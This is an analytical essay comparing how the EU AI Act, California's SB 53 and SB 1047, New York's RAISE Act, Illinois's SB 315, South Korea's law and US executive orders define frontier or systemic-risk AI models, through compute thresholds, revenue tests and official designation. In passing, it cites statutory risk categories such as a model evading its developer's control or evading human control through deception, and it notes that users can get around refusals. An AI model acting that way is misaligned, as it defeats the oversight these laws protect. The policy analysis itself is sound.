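The threshold is a weak proxy because it stays fixed while the capability level it represents changes. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and if prices kept falling by 30% a year, it would cost about $3.4 million in 2026 ($7 million × 0.7²). Many companies that nobody would call leaders can afford that. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the presumption will be wrong more and more often, even though Article 52 treats a successful challenge to it as exceptional.

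### A partly circular category

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the businesses and products that build on the model. The definition does not require anyone to have found that a particular model poses such a risk.

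The first condition restricts the definition most. If a risk can only come from high-impact capabilities, and only models that match the most advanced ones have those capabilities, then a model well behind them cannot pose a systemic risk, whatever damage it does. If criminals used a two-year-old model to disrupt hospitals in ten countries, that would be a systemic risk in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to see how it could count as one under Article 3(65), because the capability involved is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

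The definition of high-impact capabilities is itself circular. To have them, a model must match "the most advanced" models, but the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities and being among the most advanced models as equivalent. Lawyers can work with a circular definition as long as something outside it identifies the first members of the group, and the compute threshold does that. Without the threshold, officials would have to start by agreeing on a list of leading models, much as the British government did when it decided whom to invite to Bletchley.

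The definitions are not completely circular. Every systemic risk comes from high-impact capabilities, but a model with those capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk, and a provider can try to argue that its model is an exception.

The recitals also treat market reach as a separate basis for classification. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 51(1)(b) words this a little clumsily. It lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a), but point (a) covers only capabilities and sets no level of impact for comparison. The drafters presumably meant that a very widely used model can matter as much as a very capable one. That reading would let the Commission designate even the criminals' cheap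 model if enough people use it.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the category may submit arguments with its notification. Under Article 52(2), the provider must show, with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

The more promising argument is that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission wants the provider to submit whatever it has on the model's capabilities, including benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them. It strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability:

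- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the developer selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much material it can take in at once).

The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 10^26.

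The timing makes this harder. A provider should notify the Commission before training, when it can offer only forecasts of the model's capabilities, and such forecasts have a poor record. It also has to compare its planned model with the best models on the day of notification. Better models will probably exist by the time training is finished, but the Commission doesn't take that into account in its comparison.

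The provider's other option is to accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it does not pose systemic risks. It is hard to think of a model for which this would succeed. The Commission rules out arguments based on safeguards. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are how the provider meets its duty to reduce them. This seems right for filters and refusals, which users can sometimes get around. It is less clear when a developer has removed all material on dangerous viruses from the training data. The Commission could treat the removal as a safeguard and ignore it, or count it as a limit on the model's capabilities.

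Sending arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A provider therefore cannot delay the safety work by sending a weak rebuttal, but a provider with a good case must also do all of that work while it waits.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends a draft decision, and the provider has a right to respond and to see the case file. A rejection confirms that the model was in the category from the moment it met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, which presumably includes further training making the model much better than forecast. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

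### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate models that the threshold misses as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the panel is already in place, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

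The Commission has to take into account the seven criteria of the Act's Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, time or energy that training took;
- (d) the model's kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
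- (e) benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has access to;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

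This list includes most of the elements discussed at the start, from technical inputs to deployment context. The AI Office doesn't have to give them equal weight. The European Commission has said, for example, that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

The threshold of 10,000 business users is surprisingly low compared with the 45 million monthly users at which the EU's extra duties for online platforms begin. But reaching it only creates a presumption of high market impact, which is one of seven criteria, and doesn't by itself put the model into the systemic-risk category. The annex gives no number for ordinary end-users.

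Annex XIII lists seven factors without weights or a pass mark, much like Montana's old speed law, which left drivers to guess how officials would judge them. Rudy Stanko learned what the officer thought of his speed by getting a ticket, but a provider designated under Annex XIII has to comply only from the moment the Commission informs it. It therefore can't be punished for failing to predict how officials would weigh the factors. The drawback is that its obligations don't start until officials act.

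The Commission can also designate a model if its provider was required to notify the Commission and didn't. The provider's duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

| Route into the category | When the duties begin | Way out under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification |
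| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition | None stated |
| Designation on the Annex XIII criteria | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment, at the earliest six months later |

A request for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

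### Three models

**A leading model.** Suppose a company plans to train a chatbot model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and expects it to be the best in the world. The model generates text and uses far more than 10^23 FLOP, so it is almost certainly general-purpose. Its training compute is thirty times the systemic-risk threshold, so the presumption applies and the company must notify the Commission before training starts. The company has no realistic way to rebut the presumption, and its safeguards don't affect the classification.

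Contesting a model's systemic-risk classification is harder if training goes badly and the finished model turns out to be mediocre. The company will have sent its notification months earlier, when forecasts were excellent. Article 52 lets a provider present arguments "with its notification" and doesn't mention another opportunity after the finished model has been tested.

**An older model above the threshold.** Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the best when its provider notified the Commission in late 2025, but by December 2026 it no longer matches the most advanced models. By the Commission's moving standard, it no longer has high-impact capabilities. But it is still presumed to have them because its compute hasn't changed, and the time for rebutting the presumption has passed. Oddly, only providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII have the right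 to ask for reassessment, so the text gives a model that entered the category automatically no regular way to leave it. The Commission might well accept a late argument, as nothing in Article 52 forbids it.

A provider that released an identical model in early 2025 could be better off. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If this provider first notifies in 2027, the Commission will presumably compare the model with the best models of 2027, so the rebuttal should be fairly easy. The Commission would then treat two equally capable and dangerous models differently because their providers notified it at different times.

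It is not obvious that the law should stop covering the first model, since an old model can stay dangerous after better ones appear. The lack of an exit from the category happens to keep safeguards on such models. But it is a nearly random way to decide which old models still need safeguards, because it depends on paperwork rather than danger.

**A highly capable model below the threshold.** Finally, suppose a company uses distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) and matches the leading models with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is general-purpose, but the presumption doesn't apply. Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) still covers the model because it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission states that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets that condition, and Article 52(1) also seems to require a notification from the provider.

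The Commission reads the duty to notify more narrowly. Unless it adopts further benchmarks or thresholds, it recognises only compute as a trigger, under either the 10^25 rule or the rule for modified models. So this provider may have all the other duties of a systemic-risk provider without having to notify the Commission. A cautious company would comply with those duties anyway, but a less cautious one would say that it can't be sure what "match" means and wait to be designated. On the Commission's account, the designation would bind it only from the day it was informed.

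The model's benchmark results would count in favour of designation, and so would its number of users if it became popular. Its low compute and small number of parameters would count against designation. Being able to designate models below the threshold is an advantage over relying on the threshold alone, but it depends on officials or the scientific panel noticing the model and being willing to defend their judgement of it.

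### Which models are in the category

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. With such a list, readers could usually tell whether a particular model is in the category. The Commission's guidance for providers explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment through a secure platform called EU SEND. It does not name any model that a provider has notified or that the Commission has designated, or mention a successful rebuttal.

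The AI Office must have a working view of which providers are covered. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. But the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not disclose which companies had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Their best models are probably in the category, but the questioning does not confirm this.

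Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this category, but not the models whose providers successfully argued that they should be excluded. Even a complete list would therefore omit guidance that developers near the boundary need. In deciding to exclude a model, officials have to say how far behind the leading models it must be before it no longer "matches" them.

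## Frontier models and large frontier developers in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not compare a model with "the most advanced" ones. Officials cannot add a model below the threshold or exempt one above it. The developer's revenue determines how many of the Act's duties apply.

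### Four definitions

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definitions from section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Four of them determine who has to comply, and each builds on the one before.

Under the Act, a foundation model is an AI model that is trained on "a broad data set", "designed for generality of output", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". These phrases are about as vague as the EU's "wide range of distinct tasks", and the Act doesn't add a rule of thumb like the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP. The design condition also differs from the EU's approach because it seems to depend on what the developer was trying to build. A model built for one task that turned out to be versatile might fail it. This probably matters little for now, since most companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run want a general-purpose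 model.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California took the number from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and it is ten times the EU's threshold. The law counts integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to simpler arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

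A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. In law, "person" includes a company, but a company that only sells access to somebody else's model is not a frontier developer.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner.

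Revenue counts only once a company has passed the compute threshold. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a frontier developer. A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but not a large one. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model purely on weather records is not a frontier developer, because the model is not a foundation model.

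### What the revenue test changes

The table shows the main duties in each tier. The penalty information comes from Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model on release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
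| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Smaller developers have light duties. They must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and the languages it supports, which most companies would publish anyway. Nearly all the duties that cost money or require safety staff apply only to large frontier developers.

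The penalty provision (last row) covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, still has a legal duty to report a serious incident within 15 days, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to do so.

### No capability test, rebuttal or designation

SB 53 sets no minimum level of performance for frontier models. A general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs poorly. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced models, but SB 53 has no procedure for making that argument.

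SB 53 also gives no official the power to designate a model as a frontier model. The European Commission could designate the distilled model from the EU examples, which matched the leading models with only 6 × 10^24 operations, but no Californian official could do so, even if the model proved very dangerous.

The legislators knew about this gap and wrote in the Act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. So the gap was partly a choice, although a model that matches the leading models using little compute isn't really "behind the frontier" in the ordinary sense.

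In return, a company can work out whether the law applies to it without knowing its competitors' scores or guessing how an official will weigh seven criteria. Disagreements between the state and a company will mostly be about arithmetic.

The duties are also mostly about disclosure, which fits Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

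### Where danger comes in

None of the four definitions mentions danger. The Act has a separate definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer will "materially contribute" to a disaster by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

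- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property, so share losses from a stock market crash caused by a model would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

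The condition that a model act without meaningful human oversight applies to cyberattacks and crimes but not to weapons. If a terrorist group follows a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, the weapons item covers the model's expert-level assistance even though humans were in charge. But if hackers closely supervise a model while it shuts down a power grid, and 100 people die, the cyberattack item doesn't seem to apply.

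SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so it can't help decide which models are frontier models. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations helped someone kill 200 people with a nerve agent, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if no tester can get it to do anything harmful.

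The definition of catastrophic risk determines what the duties cover. A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds if so. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The ban on misleading statements covers a company's claims about catastrophic risk from its models.

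SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own capability thresholds and use them to decide on precautions. Whether the law applies depends on the amount of compute, not on these thresholds. A developer that finds its model harmless can write a short, reassuring risk assessment, but the developer stays in the category.

### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

SB 53 is California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 used the term "covered model", and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of that term's definition.

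The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well, on common benchmarks for general performance, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *in 2024*.

Because a model needed to pass only one of the tests, the performance test could only add to the models covered. It was meant to keep the law from becoming outdated as developers learned to do more with less compute. According to an estimate the British government used in 2023, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year. At that rate, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could match one trained with 10^26 in 2024. The May version would have covered the newer model, which a plain compute threshold would miss.

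This benchmark was fixed at a particular year, unlike the Bletchley Declaration's "today's most advanced models". That kept old but dangerous models in the category, but it also meant that the category would grow without limit. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, that the price of computing falls by 30% a year, and that the amount of computing needed to reach a given standard keeps halving each year. By 2030, a model of that standard would cost about $180,000 to train ($100 million × 0.5⁶ × 0.7⁶). A law meant for a handful of giant companies would then cover university departments and wealthy hobbyists.

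Opponents argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version no longer included the performance test. It covered a model only if training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which the developer would calculate from average market prices for cloud computing. The cost test could therefore only reduce the number of models covered.

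*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that the cost test made no difference at first, since any model above 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million. On Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of about $70 million, the test would already have excluded models just above the compute threshold. In either case, falling prices would have raised the effective compute threshold every year without a vote to change it. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, then at the same 30% annual decline it would buy about 2 × 10^26 in 2026 and 6 × 10^26 in 2029.

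The final version also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that had no minimum cost for fine-tuning and gave a new Frontier Model Division the power to set the compute threshold from 2027. The final version gave that power to the existing Government Operations Agency, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum cost. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold but could not have extended the bill to cheap models.

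Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection is fair, and it applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

### The expert report and the last changes to SB 53

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report in June 2025. The group rejected general tests of developer size and advised legislators to choose a threshold that suited the purpose of each rule, but it did not recommend a particular number. It considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure, though usually best combined with other measures. It found tests of a model's risks and evidence of its effects after release promising but harder to put into practice.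 It also advised legislators to make it possible to replace both the measure and the number.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill was an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Its definitions follow them only loosely. SB 53 does combine compute with another measure, but that measure is company revenue, which is not a property of the model.

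Late amendments took the bill further from the report's advice. The committee's analysis, dated 11 September 2025, lists changes that answered opponents' concerns, and three of them affected who was covered:

- The revenue line for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The bill no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust, by regulation, the definition of the developers subject to the bill. Instead, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature every year.

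Raising the revenue threshold kept every company under the law but changed which tier some would fall into. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have moved from the upper tier to the lower one, where it doesn't have to write a safety framework and isn't subject to civil penalties. The change about foundation models is still reflected in the final text, which encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents with smaller foundation models.

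The loss of the Attorney General's power matters most in the long run, because only the legislature can now change who is covered. Besides narrowing the bill, the amendments listed by the committee cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had appeared in print only the week before, and the committee warned that some of the groups it listed as supporters or opponents might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

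### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, which resembled the definition in the final version of SB 1047. The definition did not require generality, so a weather model that exceeded both thresholds could have qualified.

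A second clause in New York's law counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer distilled it from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that distillation can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual compute. None of the other laws here has a clause aimed at it. New York's clause was a neat solution because it depended on where a model's abilities came from, so nobody had to rank models against each other. The definition of distillation did still require someone to judge whether the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities".

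The clause had two gaps. It applied only to models distilled from one that had met the compute and cost thresholds, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered. The law also imposed duties only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. If a small company had distilled a rival's best model for $6 million, the result would have counted as a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties under the law. In practice, the clause mainly kept large developers' own smaller models in the frontier category.

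Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". If she meant the definition of a frontier model, the complaint is puzzling, because the original definition had more numbers in it than its replacement. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

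The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the definitions with California's, nearly word for word. It dropped the $100 million cost floor, which widened the category to include models trained with more than 10^26 operations for less than that amount. It also narrowed the category by dropping the distillation clause and requiring a frontier model to be a foundation model. "Large developer" became "large frontier developer", with the $500 million revenue test. A startup that had spent $300 million of its investors' money on training but had hardly any customers would have had the full set of duties under the old text, but has only the light ones under the new text.

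New York's law also has a few provisions of its own. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research, which California's law does not. It defines "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies, so a government laboratory that trained a very large model would not be a frontier developer.

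New York's Department of Financial Services will have an office that can make rules to implement the law. The bill doesn't expressly allow the office to change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, and in American law regulations can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. The office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the required disclosure statement. The list should make it easy to see which companies accept that they are covered, but it won't show which of their models are covered.

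### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same core definitions as SB 53, including the three conditions for a foundation model, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the definition of catastrophic risk.

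The Illinois and California definitions differ mainly on "frontier developer". Illinois omits California's words about how much computing power a person "intends to use". It still covers someone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, which presumably means the same thing, but a company partway through a training run has slightly more room to argue that it isn't covered yet.

Illinois legislators copied California's revenue threshold for large frontier developers unchanged, but crossing it has greater consequences in Illinois. From 2028, Illinois will require these companies to pay for an independent audit every year.

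The table applies the American definitions to four hypothetical general-purpose models trained in 2026. It assumes that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and $49 million in 2026. Both smaller models perform at least as well as a 2024 model trained with just over 10^26 operations. The last column covers SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which all produce the same results.

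| Model | Operations | Cost | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | RAISE, 2025 text | SB 53 and similar laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and efficient | 2.5 × 10^25 | $12 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distilled from the giant model | 2.5 × 10^25 | $12 million | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Medium | 1.2 × 10^26 | $59 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Giant | 5 × 10^26 | $245 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

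Every definition covers the giant model. The current laws also cover the medium model, which the final SB 1047 did not, but they miss both small models, including the distilled one, which might be nearly as capable as the giant. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

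### South Korea

South Korea also uses 10^26, but its test is narrower. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry's notice on the decree set the threshold for "high-performance AI", the category that corresponds to frontier AI, at a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. The ministry chose this number with the American figure in mind.

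Some English-language accounts mistakenly give the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*.

According to Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system falls into the South Korean category only if it reaches the compute threshold, represents state-of-the-art technology, and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The law thus combines a fixed threshold, a relative definition and a test of risk.

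IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* says that because the threshold is ten times higher than Europe's, "very few models will ever meet the criteria". "Ever" is too strong, since 10^26 operations get cheaper every year, but South Korea's extra conditions will probably keep the group small. When a two-year-old model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations falls behind its rivals, it remains a frontier model in California, but in South Korea its developer can argue that it is no longer state of the art. The developer of a harmless model can also argue that it lacks the potential for serious effects. Both arguments rely on vague conditions that California left out of its definition.

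South Korea's law also has a separate category called "high-impact AI", easily confused with the EU's "high-impact capabilities". It covers AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare, energy supply and loan decisions, however little compute went into it, so even small models that are far from the frontier can have legal duties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a system can belong to both Korean categories and have both sets of duties.

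## US federal definitions: dangerous capabilities and official selection

California's law takes its figure of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and Congress does not vote on it. The order called frontier AI a "dual-use foundation model" and gave two definitions, one based on what a model can do and one based on how much computing went into it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under his own order of June 2026, officials decide which models count, using a secret test.

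### Two definitions of "dual-use foundation model"

The main definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has five parts. A dual-use foundation model:

- learns from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- shows, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

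The first four parts describe almost any large language model, so the fifth matters most. The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks, though others could count: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers of these models to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their red-team tests. This required a second definition, because a developer can't report its training plans if it has to finish and test the model before learning that the rule applies. The order therefore directed the Secretary to write "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary wrote them, the reporting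 requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

No model on the market exceeded 10^26 operations at the time. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would have been a significant step into the unknown. The July 2023 white paper that popularised "frontier AI" had already used 10^26 as an example. With no models above the threshold to test, nobody could have found that models become dangerous at that point, and the number was a reasonable guess about where the unknown began in 2023.

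The order also called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training models that might be useful for malicious hacking. Until Commerce defined those models, the test was again 10^26 operations, on a sufficiently large computing cluster. Using the same number for two different sets of dangers suggests that the drafters mostly meant to cover models bigger than any so far.

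The main definition and the placeholder covered different models. The placeholder applied to "any model", so it would have included a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even though such a model fails the main definition. It could also include a biological model without broad training data or tens of billions of parameters. The threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, which cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, an amount many university laboratories could afford. Conversely, a chatbot model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that turned out to be very good at hacking would have met the main definition, but its developer would have had nothing to report under the placeholder.

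### Judging "high levels of performance"

The order did not name anyone to judge whether a model's performance was high. The Secretary's technical conditions could have settled this for reporting, but the definition itself had no benchmark or score. If a model exploited 30 of 100 software flaws in a test, for example, it might have done far better than an amateur but far worse than a professional, and the order didn't specify which comparison mattered.

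The weapons example is a little easier to test, because "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" implies comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Testers could give two groups of novices a harmless task similar to making a weapon and let only one group use the model. Someone would still have to decide how much better that group must do for the barrier to count as "substantially" lower.

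This definition has a clear advantage over the Bletchley Declaration's because it classifies a model by the danger it poses rather than by how it compares with other models. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent therefore stays in the category after better models appear. The drawback is that more and more ordinary models will qualify as they improve.

Before a model is trained, people can only predict whether it will meet the capability definition. The drafters partly dealt with this by requiring reports from companies that showed an intent to develop "potential" dual-use foundation models. A company planning the largest training run in history could hardly deny that its model had this potential, but one planning a medium-sized model could honestly say that it expected nothing dangerous, and nobody could prove it wrong until the model was finished.

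A model still met the definition if its developer added technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. This makes sense because users can sometimes get around a refusal, and anyone who steals the model's parameters can remove the safeguards altogether. The order also required companies to report what they had done to reduce risks. Exempting models with good safeguards would have ended reports on the safeguards the government most needed to check.

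The European Commission takes a similar view of safeguards, but its guidance leaves open how to treat a model whose developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The words "easily modified" in Biden's order help because the right test is how hard it would be to restore the ability, although "easily" is vague. The model is still covered if a little further training on virology papers would restore the ability, but probably not if that would take a major research project.

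### A secret threshold for "covered frontier models"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order uses the term "covered frontier model" but sets no criteria for what counts as one. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model should be designated. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, makes the decision and must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

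The order gives the NSA director the power to set the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to a particular model, since developers are supposed to "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether theirs is covered. Presumably the NSA also applies the threshold.

The test is narrower than Biden's because it covers only hacking, one of the three dangers in his 2023 order. It would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws. But it is also broader, because a covered model doesn't have to be general-purpose, large or expensive. A specialised hacking tool could qualify, and so could a small model distilled from a bigger one, which California's law would not cover.

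There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. A published one could show attackers what to aim for, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. But a developer can't look up a classified threshold, so it has to submit its model to learn whether the model is covered.

That would be tolerable in a programme that is really voluntary. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a mistaken designation.

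The threshold may not limit the government's interest very much. According to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the agency wants access to far more than the few most dangerous models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

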